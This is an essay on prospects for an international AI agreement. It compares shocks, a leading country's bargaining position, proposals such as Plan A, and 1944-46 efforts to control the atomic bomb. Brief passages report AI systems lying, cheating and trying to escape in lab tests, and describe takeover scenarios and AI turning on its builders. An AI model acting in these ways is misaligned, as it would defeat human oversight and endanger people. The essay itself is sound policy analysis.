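Attacks on infrastructure are easier to attribute to AI. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by the speed at which it works, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic caught attackers using its coding agent to carry out most of an operation. The impression an attack makes depends less on its sophistication than on whether it disrupts everyday life. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies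 fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol.

Cyberattacks rarely come as a surprise. Films, novels and officials have warned about them for decades, and if their number rises steadily, there may never be one moment that causes alarm. The natural response is to buy better defences, many of which use AI.

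Military demonstrations may be the kind of shock least likely to lead to agreement. If new AI-written software allowed one drone to defeat ten others with the same hardware, defence ministries would probably want the software for themselves. The governments most likely to favour restraint would be those that had fallen behind, and their fear would give the leading government little reason to accept limits.

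### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 met several of the eight conditions without harming anyone. The release was sudden and surprised even many specialists, and nobody doubted that ChatGPT was AI. It reached 100 million users in about two months. Thousands of people signed open letters about the risks, and European legislators rewrote parts of their AI law to cover general-purpose models. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

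ChatGPT impressed people at least as much as it alarmed them. Within two months of its release, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and other companies hurried to build rivals. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was now recognised, but there was no finished treaty proposal and no political support for slowing down. Still, the episode led to new institutions, as Three Mile Island had. Several governments founded institutes to test advanced AI, and the British one played a part in the next alarm.

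### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI to search computer systems for weaknesses and break into them. It was intended for security testers, but attackers began using it within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). In October someone reportedly used it to break into systems at the European Commission. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against governments, police forces and other critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The same week, the American agency responsible for protecting infrastructure said it had responded to numerous attacks, according to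 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

These attacks were plausible and came early enough to act on, but they have met few of the other conditions. The FBI named no victims. Widespread outages had disrupted American services a few weeks earlier, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults, so the public saw nothing like the queues for petrol. The attacks also built up over months and were not a surprise. In June, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries had warned that major AI cyberattacks were only months away, as reported in Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months not years*.

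Both AI and people clearly played a part in the attacks. ThreatRoundup notes that humans still choose the targets and supervise the tools. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. On that evidence, it is reasonable to blame criminals and careless organisations before the developers of advanced AI.

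Governments have responded mostly with advice on defence. The FBI told organisations to watch their networks and fix known flaws. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which it called a significant step up in capability. The NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In August, large technology companies had also urged governments in an open letter to pay for cyber defence, DW reported. The "limited window" they warned of was for strengthening defences, not for making a treaty.

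The attacks did reach the diplomatic agenda. Washington reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China at the September summit (Stan, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, 2026). The summit led to the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents, but CBS News judged that it produced no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel resembles the duty to give warning that governments accepted after Chernobyl, but is much less detailed. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The two leaders announced the channel before most of the reported attacks, so the autumn wave can't explain much of why they created it.

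Later meetings brought little more. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). That same week, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to hold more talks (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Governments do have a forum for discussing cyberattacks, a permanent UN body on state conduct in cyberspace that held its first substantive meeting in July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists voluntary norms, international law and a directory of emergency contacts among the body's subjects.

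Three months is too soon to conclude that no treaty will follow, since even the Chernobyl conventions took five months. But governments were soon negotiating binding rules on the problem Chernobyl had exposed, whereas since the cyberattacks they have mainly told organisations to protect themselves. None of the diplomatic steps so far would limit what AI developers may build.

### Whether to count on a shock

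Those who think a shock is necessary can point to the ten years in which the chemical industry held off regulation, and to the weak declaration that followed ChatGPT. Politicians seldom accept large, immediate costs to prevent a harm that nobody has seen. Chatham House follows the same reasoning when it suggests that fast progress may be possible only in a crisis. But governments signed the framework convention on ozone before anyone had reported the hole, which suggests that they may be able to build institutions without a shock and still need one before they accept costly limits.

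Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a shock might help, but they warn against waiting for one. They argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt to take over that left people time to respond. Any AI disaster that humanity survives would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. The argument is strongest if AI passes quickly from being too weak to do serious harm to being too strong to stop. If progress is slower, some systems might try something dangerous and visibly fail. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help much, because people get used to such failures. They describe a collective shrug from the public after AI systems lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests.

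They also doubt that developers would know what to fix. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can't yet trace a model's bad behaviour to its source in the same way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. After Chernobyl, governments could see that they needed a rule requiring countries to warn their neighbours. If nobody can explain an AI accident, governments may not know which rule to put in a treaty.

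A shock can also speed up a race, as Sputnik did. If investigators had proved that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, governments might have agreed to stop the research, or they might have concluded that it was powerful and expanded their own programmes in greater secrecy. Much would have depended on who had an explanation and a plan ready in the first few days. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think that prepared officials could use a minor AI disaster to secure a ban on superintelligence, but officials with a plan to win the race could use the same disaster just as well.

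Governments might be able to create some of the effect of a shock without a disaster. In experiments by the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people thought climate change was having a greater impact when they were shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they were shown a gradual rise in temperature. MacAskill's proposed capability threshold would do something similar for AI, because a panel's announcement that a system had crossed it would mark a specific date in otherwise gradual progress. Governments would still have to believe the panel, and the country whose company had built the system would have the most to lose by believing it.

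## Agreement while one country is far ahead

A leading country frightened by a shock can respond by trying to get further ahead. But some people think the best time to settle terms is while one country has a large lead. The leading country has something valuable to trade, such as access to its technology or a promise to slow down. If it expects others to catch up within a few years, it also has a reason to trade its advantage for rules that will last longer than its lead.

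### Why a strong country might accept limits

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made the general case in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can exploit its position, withdraw, or build institutions that other countries will accept. Ikenberry saw institutions as an investment: the leader uses less of its power now, and in return weaker states accept rules that will still favour it after it has declined. The leader also avoids having to force everyone to obey.

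Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate them or abandon them, and institutions can ease both fears. After 1945 the United States promised to help defend its allies in Europe and stationed troops there. It also helped found the International Monetary Fund, where it had the most votes but other members could vote too. Ikenberry thought such bargains were easiest when the gap in power was very wide and the leader was a democracy, because foreigners can follow a democracy's debates and lobby its officials.

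The precedent is weaker for AI than it looks, because the United States bound itself mainly to allies and to countries it had defeated and occupied. The Soviet Union got a veto at the United Nations but stayed out of the International Monetary Fund, and NATO was directed against it. China's position today is much closer to the Soviet Union's than to France's or Japan's. The institutions also bound the United States only loosely. In August 1971, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without consulting the fund's other members, even though that exchange had been the central promise of the post-war monetary system.

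The American lead in AI is also probably not large enough yet. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) puts it at perhaps eight months, and Chan told a US congressional committee that it was several months or more. A lead that short could disappear before two governments finished negotiating. Proposals that rely on a lead therefore tend to assume that it will grow, or that each month of it will matter more as AI speeds up its own development.

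### What stands in the way

The leading country may prefer to stay ahead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop Chinese companies from evading export controls and from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favours extending the lead, partly to gain leverage in international negotiations. But a government that followed this reasoning would never have a point at which to stop and negotiate, since an 18-month lead always gives more leverage than a 12-month one. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what a country would do after reaching artificial general intelligence a year or two before its rivals, and what good it would do to stand by while they caught up.

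The follower has the opposite worry, that a mutual freeze would preserve whatever gap exists when it starts. China's government has objected to that kind of arrangement for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

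Shortly before the September 2026 summit, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Such statements are partly bargaining positions, but American controls on chip exports give Beijing a concrete reason to believe the warning.

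Even generous terms face the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, because the declining side can't trust the rising side to keep to today's terms.

Suppose AI is worth 100 units this year and another 100 next year. The leader can force a showdown, which destroys a tenth of the remaining value and gives the winner the rest. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year, but only a 30 per cent chance next year. A showdown this year is therefore worth 144 units to the leader and 36 to the follower. Both would prefer a rule that gave the leader 75 units a year and the follower 25, for totals of 150 and 50 over the two years.

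By next year, though, the follower could expect 63 units from a showdown, so it would no longer settle for 25. It can credibly promise to leave the leader at most 37 units next year. Even if the follower also gave up all 100 units this year, the leader would end up with 137, less than the 144 it expects from a showdown now.

If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, the follower could credibly promise to leave it 55 units next year, and a deal would be possible. A treaty that slowed the follower's rise might therefore help, but it would come close to the freeze that the follower objects to. Powell's result complicates the hopeful argument about leads, because a leader that expects to decline has a reason to settle now but also to use its power while it can. If AI makes the lead grow instead, the follower becomes the side that loses by waiting.

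The essay *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that powerful AI systems could eventually enforce a rising state's promises. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes the essay but predicts that this enforcement will be weak when a deal would need it.

### Three offers

Three well-known proposals would use an American lead to reach terms with China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed making China an offer from a position of strength in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The AI Futures Project published the third, Plan A, in July 2026.

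| Proposal | What the United States gives up | What China gets | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente | A share of AI's benefits, but not its lead | The benefits other countries receive, if it stops competing | Isolation, facing a stronger military coalition |
| Offer from strength | Some of the benefits, and freedom to interfere in China | A promise of non-interference, and peaceful uses of superintelligence | The United States wins the race anyway |
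| Plan A | Secret research, most of its advantage in compute, and the chance to race ahead | Time and knowledge to catch up, and the right to inspect American data centres | Washington falls back on sabotage, a race or another plan |

Amodei's coalition would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority while sharing the benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. Amodei compared this sharing to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. China would join last, once it had so few allies that giving up the contest was its best option. This resembles the Western order that Ikenberry described, with the main rival outside it until the terms are settled. The physicist Max Tegmark objected that the democracies could lose control of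 the AI they were hurrying to build, in which case the coalition would have no benefits to share.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty between near-equals could work. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, so a small head start could be decisive and each side would be tempted to break the agreement. He would make China an offer only once the United States was clearly going to win. By then China would have little to bargain with. In the earlier prize-sharing example, a leader with a 99 per cent chance of winning demands about 98 of the 100 units.

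The larger problem is that nobody could hold the United States to its promise not to interfere once it had superintelligence. China would also have its strongest reason to attack or sabotage American projects just before the offer arrived. Aschenbrenner recognised this danger and hoped the offer would prevent a last-ditch attempt to do so.

Plan A would make the deal earlier, because its forecasters value winning much less. They expect the winner of a race to have only a small lead and to be unwilling to slow down alone, and they think people would lose control of AI if the race continued. In their scenario, the deal comes in 2029 and the pause in 2035. According to *Executive summary*, a blog summary by hardlyworking1, the plan opens with each country declaring its compute and the whole world stopping training of new models, followed by a long negotiation. Training then resumes, but frontier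 companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, without a global regulator. To deter cheating, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working.

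### The dispute over Plan A's terms

Critics doubt that any version of Plan A could satisfy both governments. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the concessions most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman thinks inspections can't solve this problem because they verify compliance but don't make the terms acceptable.

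Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, shows how much of its lead the United States would give up. Before the deal it has 80 per cent of the world's compute and China has 8 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 per cent, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. If the agreement collapsed and a race began, China would be much more likely to win than it is today. If both sides destroyed the vulnerable data centres, that would roughly restore the old ratio, but China would keep the algorithms it had learned. Davidson supports the plan's basic logic and thinks it reduces the danger of an AI takeover more than it helps China, but he would prefer a version that better preserves the present balance.

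Whether these terms are too generous depends largely on how dangerous the race is. The United States would have about 64 per cent of the two countries' combined compute in 2040. Suppose, very crudely, that it would also get 64 of the 100 units at stake, and that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race if there is no catastrophe. If it saw no danger, it would demand 90 units and reject the deal. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, it would still demand 81. It would accept 64 only if it put that chance at about 30 per cent or more.

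The forecasters think the danger is well above that level. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. He accepts that the leading power would be restraining itself to get a deal, as the superpowers did over nuclear weapons, but argues that AI threatens its owner far more than nuclear weapons do, because a country could lose control of it or a president could use it to become a dictator. An American government that agreed with him would consider Plan A's terms a small sacrifice, while one that expected to control its own AI would consider them absurd, even with better inspections.

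Beijing's interest is just as uncertain. The forecasters think China would accept because it is losing the race, and Astral Codex Ten calls the deal an enforced tie that would benefit China. Critics question whether Chinese leaders see it that way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China already leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and may not think that a few months' delay in AI justifies one of the most invasive agreements in history. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are trying to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. Friedman adds that the Communist Party could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

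Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, called the plan politically naive. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the forecasters reply that the status quo is terrible for China and that its leaders will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. Krier had also asked what would happen to Taiwan, but their answer to that passage did not address this. Replying to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the forecasters conceded that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to sign, since the side falling behind usually wants a deal more.

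That concession fits how bargaining generally works, but it undercuts the idea that a lead creates a window for agreement. A large lead makes the follower keen to agree but the leader reluctant, while a small lead weakens the follower's interest. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that many objections are symmetrical, such as "America would never do it" and "China would never do it", and takes this as a sign that the plan is doing something right. It could equally mean that no terms would satisfy both governments.

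Even governments that accepted Plan A's division of power would need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a technique in 2031 that might let AI systems learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy with no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and that the two sides would tend not to accept the same procedure. The forecaster who replied said the group had debated how much structure to include, and that even this loose arrangement would be much better than none.

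A LawAI commentary describes a different arrangement, in which a joint laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would split the compute for running AI roughly equally, which is even more generous to China than Plan A. Friedman prefers to start with narrow, reversible steps, such as crisis hotlines, inspections of selected civilian data centres and some relief from export controls. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written before the September 2026 summit, Campbell (2026) likewise thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the worst risks might be possible.

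Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the United States could slow down before signing an agreement without losing much of its lead. But the forecasters put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

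### Forcing an agreement

A country that is far ahead can also threaten its rival instead of offering it something. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He wanted an international government with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons. If the Soviet Union would not join willingly, he thought the West should pressure it to join, even at the risk of war. He expected Soviet leaders to give way. If they did not, he believed war would come eventually anyway, so it was better to press them before they had the bomb.

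In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes a milder form of coercion. He argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", which it would give up in exchange for a mutual deal. But China can also apply pressure. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, and within weeks the two governments suspended their newest trade restrictions for a year.

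Sabotage is a harsher option. In Plan B, which the AI Futures Project describes but does not recommend, the United States sabotages rival AI projects to buy time. A follower could do the same to the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will disable any rival's project that seems close to giving that rival control over everyone else. The leader's data centres may therefore be most at risk when it is best placed to make threats.

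The commitment problem also applies to coercion. A threat works only if the other side believes giving in will end the pressure, but a country that gives up its AI programme is less able to resist the next demand. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

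The leader also has to be willing to carry out its threat. In a 1959 BBC interview, when he was a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, Russell said he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, but he acknowledged that a country can't make such a threat unless it is prepared to have its bluff called.

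## Attempts to control the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1946

When Russell first argued for threatening the Soviet Union, the United States was offering at the United Nations to give up its atomic monopoly on certain terms. All three supposed occasions for agreement had come up within about two years. The physicist Niels Bohr asked for talks before anyone had built a bomb. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 alarmed people everywhere, and from then on the world knew that only the United States had the weapon.

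### Before the bomb

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Americans and British were well on the way to a bomb. Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, recalled thinking that the danger might help the wartime allies overcome their differences, provided they began to consult early. In a memorandum dated 3 July 1944, he warned that without timely agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than a permanent threat to everyone. According to the longer text in Atomic Archive's *Open Letter to the United Nations*, he also expected atomic energy to transform industry and transport and wanted no nation excluded from those benefits.

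Bohr wanted talks to begin during the war because they could build trust among the allies, whereas a secret that came out later would damage it. His argument did not rely on a veil of uncertainty, because the leaders he approached knew that their countries were ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of these early efforts, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), notes that Bohr gave no details of how control would work. In March 1945 he added that simpler methods would soon put such weapons within reach of any great industrial nation, so governments would have to open every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, to international control.

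Churchill made Bohr wait five weeks before meeting him on 16 May 1944, for half an hour instead of the promised hour. Bohr's son Aage attended, and *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*, by johnw, reports his recollection that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys" and had no interest in approaching the Soviets. Roosevelt talked with Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed to Aage to like the idea. Bohr left thinking he had made an impression, but in Zaidi and Dafoe's account he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk.

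Three weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project in order to seek an international agreement. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the work.) They decided to keep the project as secret as possible, to continue their own collaboration after the war, and to have officials look into Bohr's activities.

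The Americans responsible for the project did not share others' suspicion of Bohr. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt raised the matter with him on 22 September. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had passed on Bohr's ideas, had told the president that he was worried about the project's future after the war, and Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what he meant. The next day Bush went to see General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Neither man saw much danger that Bohr would give away the project's most closely guarded secrets, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

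The Hyde Park agreement was so secret that most American policymakers did not know of it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible officials had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Soviet spies were meanwhile reporting on the bomb project, so Stalin knew more about it than much of the American government did.

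Some American officials already had ideas similar to Bohr's. At the end of September 1944, Bush and the chemist James Conant advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could control all the world's uranium. They proposed sharing the science, keeping the manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international body inspect. On 25 April 1945, Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, that the United States would probably have a bomb within four months and that no other country could match it for some years, but that it was practically certain the American position would not last (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). Zaidi and Dafoe find that little serious work on control followed, partly because the same few people were also trying to end one war and arrange the settlement of another.

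In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued that the way the United States revealed the bomb would affect the chances of a treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) reproduces the main passages. The group thought the Soviet Union would want an agreement because it feared for its own cities, so only distrust could prevent one. They argued that if the United States built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning, it would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. They suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations.

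The Franck Report also included an argument for readers who thought a treaty was hopeless. Its reasoning was that the arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, so the United States should delay the demonstration and use the time to extend its lead. Neither argument persuaded Stimson or his advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

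### From Hiroshima to the United Nations

The bomb and the war it ended led people to take radical proposals seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons: people expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in any future war, they had just seen ordinary politics fail, governments were already founding new international organisations, and the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for control. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted plans that would have intruded so far into states' affairs.

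Stimson had repeatedly changed his mind about what to ask of the Soviet Union. In December 1944 he wanted it to liberalise its domestic rule in return for atomic information. By June 1945 he thought international control or a settlement in Eastern Europe might be enough, but in July he again wanted liberalisation first. On 11 September 1945 he sent Truman a memorandum that dropped these demands. He proposed that the United States, with British backing, approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making bombs and lock up those it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain also refrained from making bombs. Under his proposal, none of the three would use a bomb unless all agreed, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

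Stimson warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He cared less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build their own than about whether they would be willing partners by then. The cabinet discussed his idea on 21 September, his last day in office. Some members thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb, partly because he had not explained how anyone would detect or punish a violation. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement made him bolder, because he could leave a legacy at little personal risk.

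In surveys that September, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Pressure at home nevertheless led Truman to commit to international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

Truman made the commitment on 15 November 1945, in a joint declaration with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) summarises the three reasons the leaders gave: the weapon was uniquely destructive, no adequate military defence against it was possible, and no country could keep a monopoly of it. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but would not share industrial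 details until there were enforceable safeguards. They also called for a United Nations commission that would work in stages. The Soviet government had no part in drafting the declaration, although Stimson had wanted to talk to it first.

The order of those stages became the main difficulty. Bush wrote a plan that month in which countries would first exchange scientific information. Inspections would come next, along with a gradual exchange of facts about raw materials and plants, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. State Department officials loosened the plan so that a new stage could start before the previous one was complete. Byrnes had once hoped the bomb would help him in negotiations, but had found that it did not. He took the officials' version to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December. He left out important passages on the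 stages, which angered Truman, and had to put them back.

Stalin agreed in Moscow to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council plus Canada, and it reported to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments took less than six months after Hiroshima to set it up, about as long as they later took to adopt the conventions that followed Chernobyl. This speed is not very surprising, because they had agreed only to hold talks.

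### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Three others were company executives, and the fifth, Oppenheimer, taught the rest the physics and did most of the drafting. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in just over seven weeks.

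The consultants began by rejecting two simpler schemes. A promise not to use atomic weapons would protect nobody. Inspection would also be inadequate if countries ran their own plants, because a reactor that lawfully produced power would also produce plutonium, which a government could divert to bombs.

They proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, own the plants that made material for bombs, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still operate research reactors, produce radioactive materials for industry and science, and eventually run power stations, but they would need a licence and would lease their fuel from the Authority.

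This arrangement would make cheating easier to recognise. Any national uranium mine would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what the government meant to do with the ore. A country that wanted a serious arsenal would also need refineries and either reactors or separation plants, and Barnard and colleagues thought the effort would be too large to hide. The Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of the inspecting as part of their ordinary work. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government to admit them.

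A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not think international guards could stop it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that a seizure would warn the others, who would have similar plants of their own. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes their estimate that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, so the scheme was designed to give the others at least a year to respond. They could have used that time to start building bombs too, whereas Plan A would let the victims of cheating destroy the cheater's data centres.

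The consultants required the Authority to gain control of raw materials first, but left most of the transition to negotiators. The United States would release its knowledge in steps, starting with the theory that other governments needed in order to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first release might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year programme. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but not necessarily when the Authority began operating. If the scheme broke down during the transition, the United States would still have its plants at home and would be in a favourable position. The consultants wrote this to reassure their own government, but it probably did not reassure the Soviet government.

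Letting countries run power stations depended on denaturing, the doubtful technique of mixing another isotope into uranium or plutonium so that it would work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Because isotopes of an element are chemically alike, a country that cheated would need a large plant to separate them. Other scientists and Groves soon objected that denaturing was impractical. In a press release on 9 April 1946, quoted at length in Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls*, the State Department estimated that a country would need one to three years to build such a plant and treat enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plant. Without reliable denaturing, ordinary power stations would also have been dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run far more of the industry than the consultants wanted.

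### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch declined to act as a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He recruited friends and business associates as advisers, few of whom knew much about atomic energy, and rewrote the plan.

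Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It kept the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but gave it a smaller role, leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies. Baruch's most important change concerned enforcement. The report had relied on early warning and left governments to decide how to respond. Under Baruch's plan, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might extend to atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

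Baruch also proposed an order of events that favoured the United States. A survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, would come first. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only once the controls and penalties were working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process while losing little.

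Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June without mentioning most of this. He proposed a treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months of it taking effect. Violating the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each country would punish offenders under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the proposal as Baruch's sequence in reverse, with disarmament before control.

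| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The Soviet Union, by opening its territory to a survey of raw materials | The United States, by destroying its bombs within three months |
| Inspection | Extensive, by an international authority with its own staff | Left to a committee, with no clear right of entry |
| Punishment and veto | Swift penalties that no country can veto | National courts, and a veto in the Security Council |
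| What the United States risks in the interim | Some of its secrets, while it keeps its bombs and plants | Disarming while the Soviet Union might be building bombs in secret |
| What the Soviet Union risks in the interim | Revealing its resources to a rival that still has the bomb | Little, unless the United States hides some of its bombs |

Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first, which raised the commitment problem again. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made this point on the Soviet Union's behalf, writing that it had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. He wrote that Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

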